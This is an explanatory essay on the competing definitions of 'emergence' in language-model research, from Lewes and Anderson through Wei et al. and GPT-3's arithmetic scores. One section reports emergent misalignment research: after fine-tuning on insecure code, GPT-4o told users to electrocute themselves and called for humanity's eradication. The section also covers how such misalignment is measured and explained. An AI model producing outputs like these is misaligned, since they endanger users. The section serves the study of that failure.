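# How machine learning papers define emergence, and why they do not agree

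## What emergence meant before language models

Emergence is a term from philosophy and the natural sciences. It means that a whole has properties that its parts lack or that are hard to work out from the parts. Scientists have applied the term to magnets, insect colonies and brains. In the 2020s it also became common in machine learning, where researchers apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These researchers disagree about what it means, and some of the disagreement is older than the models.

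In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) quote Jason Wei and colleagues, whose 2022 paper made the word "emergence" popular in the field, on the need to find out "whether more scaling will lead to further emergent abilities". Scaling here means building larger models and training them on more text. "Emergent abilities" could mean abilities that large models have and small ones lack, which is close to Wei's own definition. It could also mean abilities that nobody trained the model to have, or abilities that nobody expected. An ability can fit one of these definitions without fitting the others. For example, developers might train a model for a skill and correctly forecast that only a very large model would acquire it, while a small model might do something that no one trained it to do. Each definition also requires different evidence. Testing models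 of several sizes would show which abilities only the large ones have, but showing that nobody trained for an ability requires examining the training material, and showing that it was a surprise requires a record of what people expected beforehand.

The encyclopedia article *Emergence* derives the noun from the Latin *emergo*, to arise or come forth, and the everyday verb "emerge" keeps that sense. Facts emerge from an inquiry, and an "emerging technology" is a new one. Unlike the technical noun, the verb implies nothing about parts and wholes or about prediction, so someone who writes that a skill "emerged during training" may mean only that it appeared. Writers switch between the two senses without noticing, as the man who coined the noun did.

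### Lewes and the word "emergent"

In *Problems of Life and Mind*, the English philosopher and critic George Henry Lewes divided effects into resultants and emergents. A resultant is a sum or a difference of the forces that produce it. A planet's orbit, for example, combines the planet's forward motion with its motion towards the sun, and a student can trace each component in the result. Lewes proposed the name emergent for effects that arise from their causes "in a form which does not display the agents in action". His main example was water, which resembles neither oxygen nor hydrogen. He also pointed out that adding heat to heat gives a measurable quantity of heat, whereas adding heat to different substances makes one expand, another melt and another crystallise.

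Lewes proposed the term in 1875, on page 412 of a volume whose London edition, published by Trübner, has that date on its title page. The Boston edition of the same year, the source of the excerpt *Resultants and Emergents*, has the same wording. Some secondary sources date the term to 1877, perhaps by confusing the volume with *The Physical Basis of Mind*, which Lewes published that year as the second series of the same work. The idea is older than the term. C. Lloyd Morgan, in *Emergence* (1921), traced it to John Stuart Mill's discussion of "heteropathic laws" of causation and credited Lewes with the term.

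Lewes conflated two tests for emergence. An emergent differs in kind from its components, and we cannot trace how they produced it. Only the second test depends on what we know, and he relied on it when he had to choose. He thought a mathematical formula might some day express the unseen process, and "till then we must regard the water as an emergent". On that view, an effect can stop being emergent once we learn how its components produce it. He also conceded that, since we never know all the factors exactly, every real effect is strictly speaking an emergent, so the word no longer distinguishes some real effects from others. In the passage on water, he also wrote that it "has emerged from this process", where the verb means only "come out".

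### Large numbers of simple parts

Lewes thought emergents needed the co-operation of unlike things, whereas the physicists who took up the subject a century later were interested in what happens when a great many similar things come together.

*More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972) fully accepts that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws. It rejects the "constructionist" assumption that anyone who knows those laws can start from them and reconstruct the world. Anderson, a physicist, illustrated this with molecules of increasing size. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. A quantum effect lets the nitrogen pass through the base and turn the pyramid inside out about thirty billion times a second, so over time the molecule favours neither direction, as the symmetry of the laws requires. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy,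 flips at a tenth of that rate. In phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, nobody had observed flipping at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule has about forty atoms, and the sugar molecules that living things make all twist the same way and never flip. Physicists use the term "broken symmetry" for cases like this, where an object lacks the symmetry of the laws it obeys.

Anderson argued that a physicist who knew only the laws would have had great difficulty predicting such structures. His best example was superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance in certain cold materials, because physicists had every fundamental law they needed thirty years before anyone explained it.

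Two details of Anderson's article matter for how machine learning researchers later interpreted the idea. Anderson did not use the word "emergence", which later readers supplied. And in his series of molecules, flipping slows gradually with size instead of stopping abruptly at a particular one. In his account, mathematically sharp changes, the phase transitions of physics, appear only in the limit of infinitely many particles, which large pieces of matter approach. His small molecules therefore do not show that a large enough increase in size produces a sudden jump.

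Ten years later a physicist put the word into the title of a paper about neural networks. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, asked whether memory might stand to neurons as a vortex stands to the particles of a fluid. His model has N neurons, each either on (V = 1) or off (V = 0), and a number Tᵢⱼ for the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i. At random moments each neuron adds up the strengths of its connections from the neurons that are on. It switches on if the total exceeds a threshold and off if the total falls short. To store a set of patterns, Hopfield fixed the connections by the rule

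Tᵢⱼ = Σₛ (2Vᵢˢ − 1)(2Vⱼˢ − 1),

which adds 1 for every stored pattern s in which the two neurons agree and subtracts 1 for every pattern in which they differ. When connections are equally strong in both directions, the quantity E = −½ Σ Tᵢⱼ Vᵢ Vⱼ never rises as the neurons update. The network therefore runs downhill until it settles, and if the stored patterns lie at the low points, a network that starts from a fragment of a memory will usually slide into the whole of it. Hopfield imagined a journal reference recovered in full from the scrap "& Wannier, (1941)".

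The simulations supported this within limits. With 30 neurons and five stored memories, the network reached the nearest memory more than 90% of the time when the starting pattern differed from it in at most five neurons. The success rate fell smoothly as more neurons differed. A network of N neurons could store about 0.15N memories before errors became severe. With 100 neurons and 15 memories, about half the memories remained nearly intact and the others changed into quite different patterns.

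No single neuron in this network holds a memory or carries out a search. Hopfield used "emergent" in his title to mean that useful computation is a collective property of many simple, equivalent components, rather than the product of circuitry that an engineer has laid out piece by piece. He did not mean that the computation was unintended, since he chose the connection strengths so that the network would recall those patterns.

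### Weak and strong emergence

Saying that something "could not have been worked out from the parts" can mean very different degrees of impossibility, and philosophers have tried to separate them. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) begins with examples such as a tornado, which consists only of air and water molecules but holds together and travels in a way that seems independent of any particular molecule. Bedau says that emergent things in general depend on underlying processes and are also somehow autonomous from them, and that the puzzle is how both can be true.

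Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, distinguishes strong from weak emergence. A phenomenon is strongly emergent if truths about it are not deducible, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. It is weakly emergent if those truths are merely unexpected, given the principles that govern the lower level. By this standard a tornado is weakly emergent at most, since a being that knew the position and motion of every molecule, and could calculate without limit, could presumably deduce the storm. Chalmers recognises only one clear case of strong emergence, consciousness. One of his reasons is that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of brains could still not deduce what it is like to see red.

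Bedau uses the term "weak emergence" differently. He calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules governing the parts, the starting state and any outside influences, "but only by simulation". He illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. The behaviour of some patterns is easy to work out. For example, the five-cell "glider" keeps moving one square diagonally every four steps. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, throws off debris and gliders in all directions, and Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it would grow forever except to run the game.

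This definition does not depend on surprise. Bedau argues that even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps, so the need to simulate does not come from human limitations. Chalmers took nearly the opposite view in a 1990 note attached to his paper, where he wrote that "Emergence is a psychological property", which depends on what an observer finds interesting and hard to deduce. The two also disagree about strong emergence. Bedau, following the philosopher Timothy O'Connor, ties it to downward causation, in which a whole affects its parts through a power that does not come from the parts' activity. He thought this "uncomfortably like magic" and could find no thriving science that used it. So even an author who specifies "weak emergence" still has to say whether the claim is about an observer's expectations or about the need to simulate.

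Strong emergence has little bearing on the abilities of language models, because a model's output is the result of a long calculation that anyone who has the model can repeat. Weak emergence applies more easily, but it may be too broad. Nobody has a general shortcut for finding out what a large trained network will write, so even its most ordinary sentences may count as emergent on Bedau's definition. Chalmers's 1990 note describes emergence more narrowly, as complex and interesting behaviour that comes from simple mechanisms combined in simple ways. He counted neural networks as a good example and ordinary computer programs as a poor one, since a program's complexity comes only from its programmer. A modern language model falls somewhere between the two, because its units and training rule are simple but training leaves it with billions of individually adjusted connections.

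Philosophers compare a whole with its own parts, whereas machine learning researchers mostly compare a large model with a smaller one, or a model's behaviour with what its makers intended.

### How developers train and test a language model

A language model is a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which may be a word or a piece of one. Its parameters, or weights, are numbers that play roughly the same role as Hopfield's connection strengths, but they start out random instead of being set by a formula. During training, the network is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this process across the whole body of text.

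The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is about 0.69 if that probability was 50% and about 2.30 if it was 10%. Researchers average the loss over a lot of text, and lower is better. After this first stage, called pre-training, developers usually train the model further to follow instructions.

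Scale is the size of a model or of its training, and researchers measure it in parameters, training data or computation. These three tend to grow together but don't have to, so two graphs "against scale" may have different quantities on the horizontal axis. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to existing models, that predicts a model's loss from its scale. It is usually a power law, in which each doubling of scale removes the same fraction of the loss that more scale can remove. It forecasts how well a model will predict text on average, but not whether the model will be able to do a specific task such as long division.

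Researchers test models with a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, and a metric, the rule that turns the answers into a score. Suppose a question asks for 123 + 456. Under the exact match metric, 579 earns full credit and 578 earns none, like any other wrong answer. Another metric might give credit for each correct digit. A scaling curve plots such scores, or the loss, against scale for a family of models.

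Most of these tests rely on in-context learning, in which a model does a task from instructions or examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, a researcher might type three English words, each followed by its French equivalent, and then a fourth English word. A model that is good at continuing text will supply the French. Researchers call this few-shot learning when the prompt includes examples. In pre-training, the developers trained the model only to predict the next token, so whether anybody trained it to translate depends on whether translations in the pre-training text count as translation training.

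## Emergence as behaviour nobody trained for

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), by more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University, proposed the name "foundation model" for a model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many different tasks. The paper summarises the significance of these models in two words, "homogenization" and "emergence". Homogenization refers to a few models becoming the basis of many applications. By the paper's definition, emergence means that a system's behaviour is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed".

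"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" describes the history of artificial intelligence as a steady growth of emergence. Early programmers wrote out how to do a task. From the 1990s, machine learning systems learned how to do it from examples, although for images and sentences experts still had to write code to extract the useful features. After about 2010, deep neural networks learned the features as well. Foundation models then acquired whole functions, such as in-context learning, that nobody had built. Emergence in this sense is a matter of degree, and even a simple statistical classifier has a little of it.

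Bommasani and colleagues' main example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion, and was capable of in-context learning. They call this ability "an emergent property that was neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". The words "nor anticipated to arise" add surprise, which is not part of their definition, and in the same passage they attribute the property to scale. In the chapter on safety, four of the authors call capabilities emergent because they change in unexpected ways as models grow, but concede that GPT-2 already showed faint signs of in-context learning. In *Foundation models in brief*, Schneider (2022) also calls in-context learning emergent, because the model answers kinds of queries it was not trained on.

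The best argument for the definition is that developers train a language model to predict the next token, without specifying translation, arithmetic or learning from examples as goals. The model acquires such skills only to the extent that they help it predict text, and the developers find out afterwards which ones it has. Hopfield, by contrast, set the connections of his network so that it would recall particular patterns, which is much closer to constructing the behaviour explicitly.

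The examples in the safety chapter fit this reading. To predict persuasive writing well, a model may have to acquire a general capability to produce arguments. A robot that learns by imitating people on video might try to punch its operator if the videos include boxing matches. Both behaviours count as emergent in this sense because nobody asked for them, even though the training data contain many examples of them. This kind of emergence matters in practice because nobody can work out all of a model's capabilities from its design, and because every product built on the model inherits flaws that its makers may not know about.

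The weak point of this definition is that developers also choose the data. When a model does a task badly, they commonly collect or create more examples of that task and train again. They have then specified the behaviour by demonstration, even if the objective is still to predict the next token. Bommasani and colleagues thought GPT-3 might have learned to add small numbers from examples of addition in its training text, "though not necessarily".

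### Whether the data already contained it

Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, base their objection on that uncertainty. They find at least four uses of "emergent properties" in the field and give the most attention to this one, which they restate as a property that a model exhibits without explicit training for it. For a system that learns from text, they argue, "without explicit training" could mean either that the model saw no training data for the property or that it saw such data without the developers knowing.

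Rogers and Luccioni use chess to illustrate the second possibility. ChatGPT can produce chess moves that look plausible but are often illegal. Its developers may never have set out to teach it chess, but the web contains many chess transcripts, so anyone should expect a model that imitates web text to produce something similar. Calling this behaviour emergent describes what the developers did not know about their data. Rogers and Luccioni remark that, if the word means this, training a language model is a very expensive way to discover what is on the web.

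The first possibility would be a substantive claim about the model, and proving it would require showing that nothing in the training data could have been the basis for the model's answers. Outsiders cannot do this for a commercial model with undisclosed data. Rogers and Luccioni argue that in 2024 nobody could do it for open models either, because researchers had no detailed studies relating the evidence in a training corpus to a particular output, or even a method for doing so. They knew of no evidence that any emergent property in this sense existed, and they called the belief in such properties a hypothesis, "if not wishful thinking".

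Rogers and Luccioni argue that writing new test questions does not rule out overlap with the training data, because a newly worded question may still closely resemble something in that data, and researchers could check for little beyond exact matches. They cite a finding that about 30% of the test questions in three popular benchmarks had near-duplicates in those benchmarks' own training sets, which are tiny compared with the corpus of a language model. Some training text may also not be public. Thousands of researchers had submitted their trickiest test cases to OpenAI's models, and until the spring of 2023 the company's default policy allowed it to train on such submissions. Rogers and Luccioni also note that Bubeck and colleagues (2023) concluded from newly written tests that GPT-4 had an advanced "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people believe, but at least two later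 studies concluded the opposite.

They also point to signs that models do better on material they saw in training. ChatGPT and GPT-4 scored higher on older benchmarks than on newly released ones, and in an evaluation of 30 models, the more accurate ones were more likely to reproduce copyrighted text. These findings suggest that exposure raises scores, but they don't show that it accounts for any particular ability, because a larger model could be better both at memorising and at other tasks.

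The argument is persuasive about the burden of proof, but it doesn't fully explain what Bommasani and colleagues meant, because neither of the two possibilities covers the boxing robot. Its engineers might know that the videos include boxing and still never have asked for punches. However, a definition that covers the robot also covers ChatGPT's chess and nearly everything else a language model does besides predicting text.

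The first possibility is difficult to apply because "training data for a property" has no obvious boundary. The training data of a model that correctly adds 123 and 456 may not have contained that sum, but it surely contained other sums and probably some lessons on how to add. If the lessons count as training data for the property, almost no ability of a language model will qualify as emergent, whereas a great many will if only the identical sum counts. Anyone auditing the data must therefore first decide how similar an example has to be to count.

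Other researchers use the word for what pre-training teaches. In *Honey, I Shrunk the Language*, Deshpande, Pechi and colleagues (2023) asked how small a model could be and still benefit from pre-training. They describe this as asking when abilities "begin to emerge". They took a vocabulary of 21,000 words from transcripts of speech to children and kept only passages of Wikipedia, books and web text that used no other words. They then pre-trained more than 70 models, with 1 million to 100 million parameters, to fill in missing words. After training the models further on a set of language-understanding tasks, they compared them with models that had not been pre-trained. Pre-training helped even a model with 1.25 million parameters.

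Rogers and Luccioni regard this usage as the opposite of Bommasani's and suggest that "learned properties" would do just as well. They have a good point, because Deshpande and colleagues explicitly trained each model on the tasks before testing it. A follow-up, *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models* (2024), left out this task training. It trained 36 models of up to 165 million parameters only to predict the next token, some on simplified English and some on standard text, and then tested them. It asked whether simpler data could "unlock" emergent abilities in small models, which treats the choice of training text as a possible cause of an emergent ability. That makes sense under Bommasani's definition, but not if "emergent" means that the data contained nothing relevant.

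### In-context learning as the explanation

In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested whether emergent abilities remain once in-context learning is removed. A good score on a few-shot test may show only that the model is good at picking up patterns from the examples in its prompt, not that it has an ability specific to the task. Rogers and Luccioni report that in-context learning mostly accounted for the "emergent abilities" of the 18 models in the study.

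If this is right, there are fewer abilities to explain. A model that solves logic puzzles and spelling puzzles after seeing three examples of each may have one general skill, learning from examples, instead of two special ones. But a low score without examples is hard to interpret. Examples show a model what kind of answer is wanted as well as how to find it, so a model may fail without them because it has misread the request. Bommasani and colleagues had already noted that small changes in the wording of a prompt could have large effects on performance, and that GPT-3 became much better at addition when the numbers had commas in them.

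The result also does not contradict the definition from Bommasani and colleagues, because in-context learning was what they called emergent. Lu and colleagues challenged a different idea, that a model can beat random guessing at a task without explicit training on it. Some writers have merged the two meanings. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) records a "tacit consensus in the media" that emergent abilities are in-context learning, and a related use of "emergent" for anything that develops implicitly while a model learns to predict text.

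Several findings suggest that in-context learning comes from the training data. Bommasani and colleagues describe a theory that it arises because ordinary documents usually keep to one subject over many sentences. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the subject from what came before, and the same skill would let it infer a task from a few examples. Rogers and Luccioni cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2022), which suggest that Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, learn in context only after training on sequences with a structure similar to the test sequences.

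A study by Elhady and colleagues, summarised by Berti and colleagues, shows how easily a change of training data can destroy in-context learning. The researchers took a model trained mainly on English and trained it further on another language, such as Basque. They measured in-context learning with puzzles that contain no natural language, such as finding the odd number in a list of even ones. When the new training text included no English, the model lost nearly all of its in-context learning within 2,000 training steps. When the text included 20% English, it kept more than 94%. The training objective was the same in both cases. Nobody trained the model specifically for in-context learning, but the choice of text helped determine whether the model kept it.

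### Tracing abilities to training data

Since Rogers and Luccioni wrote, researchers have made progress on the methods that they found missing. The field is called training-data attribution, and it starts from a counterfactual question: how would the model's answer have changed if a certain piece of text had not been in the training data? If L is the loss on a given answer, then

influence of a text = L(after training without the text) − L(after training with it).

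A positive number means that the text made the answer more likely. To measure this directly, researchers would have to retrain the model for each text, which is far too expensive for a large corpus, so they estimate it from the finished model. One common estimate, the influence function, approximates how the trained parameters would shift if a text counted for slightly more or less.

Such estimates need checking, which again means retraining. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) applies influence functions to the way models generalise grammar, and validating its attributions by retraining took about 5,700 GPU hours. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a procedure that needs less computation. The procedure adjusts a model in two opposite directions, by gradient descent and by gradient ascent, and finds the training texts whose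 loss differs most between the two versions. The paper reports strong agreement with models retrained from scratch.

Another approach is to search the training corpus itself. *OLMoTrace* (2025) traces a model's outputs back to trillions of training tokens, so a corpus's size no longer rules out a search. The closest study to an audit of abilities is by Wang and colleagues (2025), as described by Berti and colleagues. It covers the Pythia models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a corpus open to inspection. For several tasks, the researchers collected pairs of related phrases, one from a question and one from its answer, and counted how often each pair occurs together in the Pile. They then measured how closely these counts tracked the probabilities a model gave to its outputs.

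For trivia questions, the correlation grew with model size and passed 0.35 in the largest model, where 1 would mean a perfect match in rank. For mathematical word problems and translation, it fell as models grew, and the larger models' translations contained more phrases that did not occur in the corpus. A separate estimate of influence showed a similar pattern. Documents that contained the phrase pairs had a large influence on trivia answers, a moderate one on a broad set of exam questions and almost none on translation.

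This method partly meets the demand for an audit, because it compares a whole corpus with a model's behaviour. For factual recall, it supports Rogers and Luccioni's suspicion that the answers come from the training data, although a correlation of 0.35 leaves much unexplained. It does not show that the Pile lacks training data for translation or arithmetic, because it counts only particular pairs of phrases. A textbook that explains long division in other words would not add to the count. A search of this kind that finds little shows that the model is not repeating common phrase pairs, but the ability may still come from training data that the search was not designed to find.

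The choice of method also affects the conclusion. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (2026), which compares methods, warns that relying on a single family of them may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their claim. All of these methods require access to the training text, so Rogers and Luccioni's objection still applies in full to commercial models whose corpora are secret.

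Attribution could also change what developers intend. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) proposes judging attribution methods by how much they help developers make decisions about pre-training, and argues that their distinctive value is in explaining why some texts matter. A developer who learns which texts teach a skill, and adds more of them for that reason, is close to training for it on purpose. The skill would then be less emergent, in Bommasani's sense, in the next model.

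### Emergent misalignment

The audit is easier for fine-tuning, the further training that developers give a model after pre-training, because the data set is small enough to inspect in full. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming after they fine-tuned it only on computer code with security flaws. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. This effect became known as emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers or users want. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect was discovered by accident.

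The original test asked the model eight open-ended questions. A second language model gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence; the coherence threshold excludes gibberish. Most later studies kept this method, but critics have found that the measured rate changes with the judge, the thresholds and the format of the answers, so a reported percentage means little without those details.

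Domingues and colleagues set three conditions for calling misaligned behaviour "emergent". Fine-tuning must cause an increase in the behaviour, both the prompt and the harmful content must lie outside the subject of the fine-tuning data, and the change must not be a mere loss of competence. A model that gives bad medical advice after training on bad medical advice does not qualify. The second condition gives Bommasani's "neither specifically trained for" a boundary that researchers can test. To decide how similar is too similar, Domingues and colleagues sorted their test items into 15 subjects and, for each fine-tuned model, removed the items that shared a subject with its fine-tuning data. The boundary does not cover pre-training data.

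The researchers applied the test to eight models and thirteen fine-tuning data sets, using 3,202 items that covered eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans. For twelve of the data sets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misalignment, which suggests that the harmful answers cause the effect, not fine-tuning alone. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways. The researchers trained each model only once on each data set, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

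In a smaller study, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. One version used the answers readers had upvoted most, and the other used those they had downvoted most. Both versions produced broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers produced more. One possible reason is forgetting. Developers train a model to behave safely after pre-training, and any further training may undo some of that and let earlier behaviour return. If so, part of what researchers call emergent misalignment was in the model before it was fine-tuned on anything harmful.

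The best-known explanation is also about what the model learned earlier. Researchers at OpenAI found patterns inside the network that they linked to a misaligned "persona", and they could steer the behaviour by changing those patterns. On this account, a model sees a lot of text by and about unpleasant people in pre-training, and fine-tuning on harmful answers makes it more likely to write as they do. The behaviour would then be a poor example of emergence in Rogers and Luccioni's first sense, because the training data already included text of this kind.

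Others look to the training process. Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn a general tendency to misbehave more easily than one confined to a single subject, and that the general tendency is also more stable. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning rate schedule of one fine-tuning and found no variant that learned the harmful data equally well but behaved appreciably better elsewhere, which is consistent with this argument.

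Li and colleagues reject the persona account and argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation that can be predicted before the harmful training starts. They ran six models on 822 questions from real users and recorded the models' activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes text. They measured how far each question's activations lay from the average for the fine-tuning data. Across twelve combinations of model and data set, questions closer to the fine-tuning data tended to get more harmful answers after the training. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before the training. They found no such trend when they instead gave a model an evil persona through its prompt.

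They also changed the format of the fine-tuning data without changing its content, for example by rewriting medical advice as computer code, and misalignment fell by about half on average. They tested an earlier claim that different harmful data sets push a model in the same internal direction. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar in one model (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model that had learned bad medical advice made it behave worse.

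The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well one can predict a single answer. Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer of the network that gave the best result, although many other layers showed the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict scores on individual questions from activations before fine-tuning, and could account for 20% to 50% of the variation. Both methods rank questions by how badly a model will answer them, and Betley's team could not have used either to predict that insecure code could have this effect at all. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause still unknown, because supporters of each explanation have used different models, data and training methods, so nobody can test one explanation against another.

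These predictions affect one of the two conditions in Bommasani's remark about GPT-3, which were that the behaviour was neither trained for nor anticipated. Emergent misalignment was a surprise in 2025 but is much less of one now, so it is becoming harder to call emergent on the grounds that nobody anticipated it, much as Lewes thought water would stop counting as emergent once somebody had found the formula. It still meets the condition about training, because a person who fine-tunes a model on insecure code is still not trying to train it to recommend violence.

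## Emergence as an ability that only larger models have

The definition that popularized the word "emergence" in machine learning compares models of different sizes and does not require anyone to audit training data. It goes back to a blog post.

Jacob Steinhardt (2022), in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, used "emergence" for qualitative changes that result from quantitative increases in scale, an idea he took from Anderson. A small amount of uranium does nothing remarkable, but a large amount, packed densely enough, produces a nuclear reaction. In small populations almost everybody had to farm or hunt, but in larger ones many people could specialise in other work. Steinhardt counted both as emergence, although the reaction starts abruptly and specialisation developed gradually. He used "phase transition" only for the abrupt cases.

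Steinhardt's examples from AI were just as varied. One was machine learning itself, which researchers had discussed since the 1950s but which became a dominant approach only in the 1980s and 1990s, as the price of a gigabyte of storage fell from over $100,000 in 1981 to about $9,000 in 1990. Another was few-shot learning in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which he described as unexpected, as appearing only at large scale and as something nobody had explicitly trained for, so it satisfies three definitions of emergence. A week later, in *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor* (2022), he summarised emergent behaviour as new capabilities "not explicitly designed or intended" that arise simply from scaling, which is close to the definition from Bommasani and colleagues.

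Steinhardt was interested in forecasting. He wrote that most machine learning researchers predict the future by extending current trends, and that this method fails if qualitatively new behaviour keeps interrupting the trends. He thought such interruptions were becoming more frequent, but conceded that selection bias had probably affected his list of examples.

Five months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) adapted and narrowed Steinhardt's general definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called a language model's ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models" but is present in larger ones. This excludes changes such as cheaper storage, which is not an ability of a model. They also dropped Steinhardt's distinction between gradual and abrupt changes. When an ability is emergent, they wrote, performance on a scaling curve stays near random until the model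 reaches a critical scale and then rises well above random, a change they called a phase transition.

### The parts of the definition

Wei's definition and the sentences explaining it make four claims about an emergent ability: small models lack it, larger models have it, nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models, and scores on it stay near random up to a threshold.

Whether a small model lacks an ability depends on how the ability is measured. Wei and colleagues examined six emergent tasks on LaMDA, a family of Google language models, and measured the loss on the correct answers as well as the usual scores. The loss improved even among the smaller models, whose scores were still near random, so these models were getting better at the tasks in a way the scores did not measure. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the choice of metric produces the apparent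 jump in ability, and Wei replied to them.

The requirement that larger models have the ability is also loose. A model has to score "substantially above random", but the definition gives no number and does not require the model to be good at the task. On a multiple-choice test with four options, where guessing gets about 25%, a score of 45% could qualify.

The abstract concludes, with the word "thus", that emergent abilities "cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models" because smaller models lack them. This does not follow, because an ability can be absent at smaller sizes and still be predictable. For example, a parent can use a growth chart to estimate when a child who is too short to reach a shelf will be able to reach it.

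The conclusion follows only if the small models' scores show no trend and the forecaster has nothing but those scores. A list of the child's failed attempts to reach the shelf would give no clue to when she will succeed, but her height would. The abstract in Google Research's listing of the same paper is worded differently and argues in a better order. It starts with the near-random scores of small models and concludes from them that nobody can predict emergent abilities by extrapolating a scaling law. The argument therefore depends on the small models' scores being flat, and the absence of the ability in those models is not enough.

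The word "simply" limits the claim to one method of forecasting, but the limit is easy to miss. The abstract also calls emergent abilities "an unpredictable phenomenon", and Wei and Tay (2022) wrote in a company blog post, *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, that performance on some tasks "does not improve in a predictable fashion". The paper also calls emergent few-shot tasks unpredictable because pre-training does not explicitly include them. This second reason uses the definition of emergence as behaviour nobody trained for, which has no logical connection with a threshold in size.

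Scaling laws predict a model's loss well, but the loss is not enough to forecast its scores on particular tasks. Ganguli and colleagues (2022) describe why in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, which lists "smooth, general capability scaling" and "abrupt, specific capability scaling" as two features of the same models. The loss is an average over a broad range of text, and any one task is a tiny part of it. Suppose that sums account for one token in every 100,000, and that a larger model's loss on them is 0.10 instead of 2.30. The larger model then gives the right token a probability of about 90%, up from 10%. This large improvement at arithmetic lowers the average loss over all text by only 0.000022, which is too little to notice on a graph.

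Ganguli and colleagues point out that scaling laws make it less risky to invest in large models, because a company can be fairly sure that a larger model will be better overall, even without knowing what it will be better at. They also claim less than Wei does. They observe that performance on a specific task "can sometimes" emerge abruptly and unpredictably, whereas Wei makes unpredictability part of the definition of emergence.

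### Three-digit addition in GPT-3

Both Steinhardt and Wei's team cite GPT-3's arithmetic results as an example of a phase transition. Brown and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and tested eight sizes of the model on 2,000 addition problems. They drew both numbers at random from 0 to 999 and gave credit only for exactly correct answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with no worked examples in the prompt and with fifty.

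| Parameters | No examples | Fifty examples |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 0.10% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 0.05% | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.10% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 0.10% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 0.25% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 1.40% | 8.40% |
| 175 billion | 34.2% | 80.4% |

With fifty examples, the scores follow the pattern that Wei and colleagues describe, staying below 1% for the six smallest models and then rising to about 8% and 80% for the two largest. Wei's team says that three-digit addition and subtraction emerge at 13 billion parameters.

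It is less clear that the smaller models lacked the ability. The most likely sum of two such numbers is 999, and a model that always answered 999 would get about 2 of the 2,000 problems right. The smallest model got only 3 right, but the model with 6.7 billion parameters got 18. That is too few to be useful, but about nine times as many as always answering 999 would get. Anyone who calls this score "near random" has to decide how much better than guessing a model must do before its success counts.

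The threshold also depends on the prompt. Without examples, the 13-billion-parameter model got only 1.4% right, so addition would seem to emerge at 175 billion parameters instead. More examples did not always help, since the same model scored 15.4% with one example, nearly twice its score with fifty.

These results also do not show how sharp the change was. The largest model has more than thirteen times as many parameters as the second largest, and Brown and colleagues tested no models in between. Performance might jump at 100 billion parameters or improve steadily between the two sizes.

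How badly extrapolation fails depends on which models the forecaster has already tested. If she plots the scores against the logarithm of the number of parameters, a straight line through the results for 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters predicts a score of about 1.4% at 175 billion, which is far too low. If she also has the 13-billion-parameter model, a line through the last two points predicts 38%, and an S-shaped logistic curve through the same points predicts more than 99%. Neither forecast is accurate, but she would know that a large improvement was likely, so the ability would be a complete surprise only if she had stopped testing at 6.7 billion.

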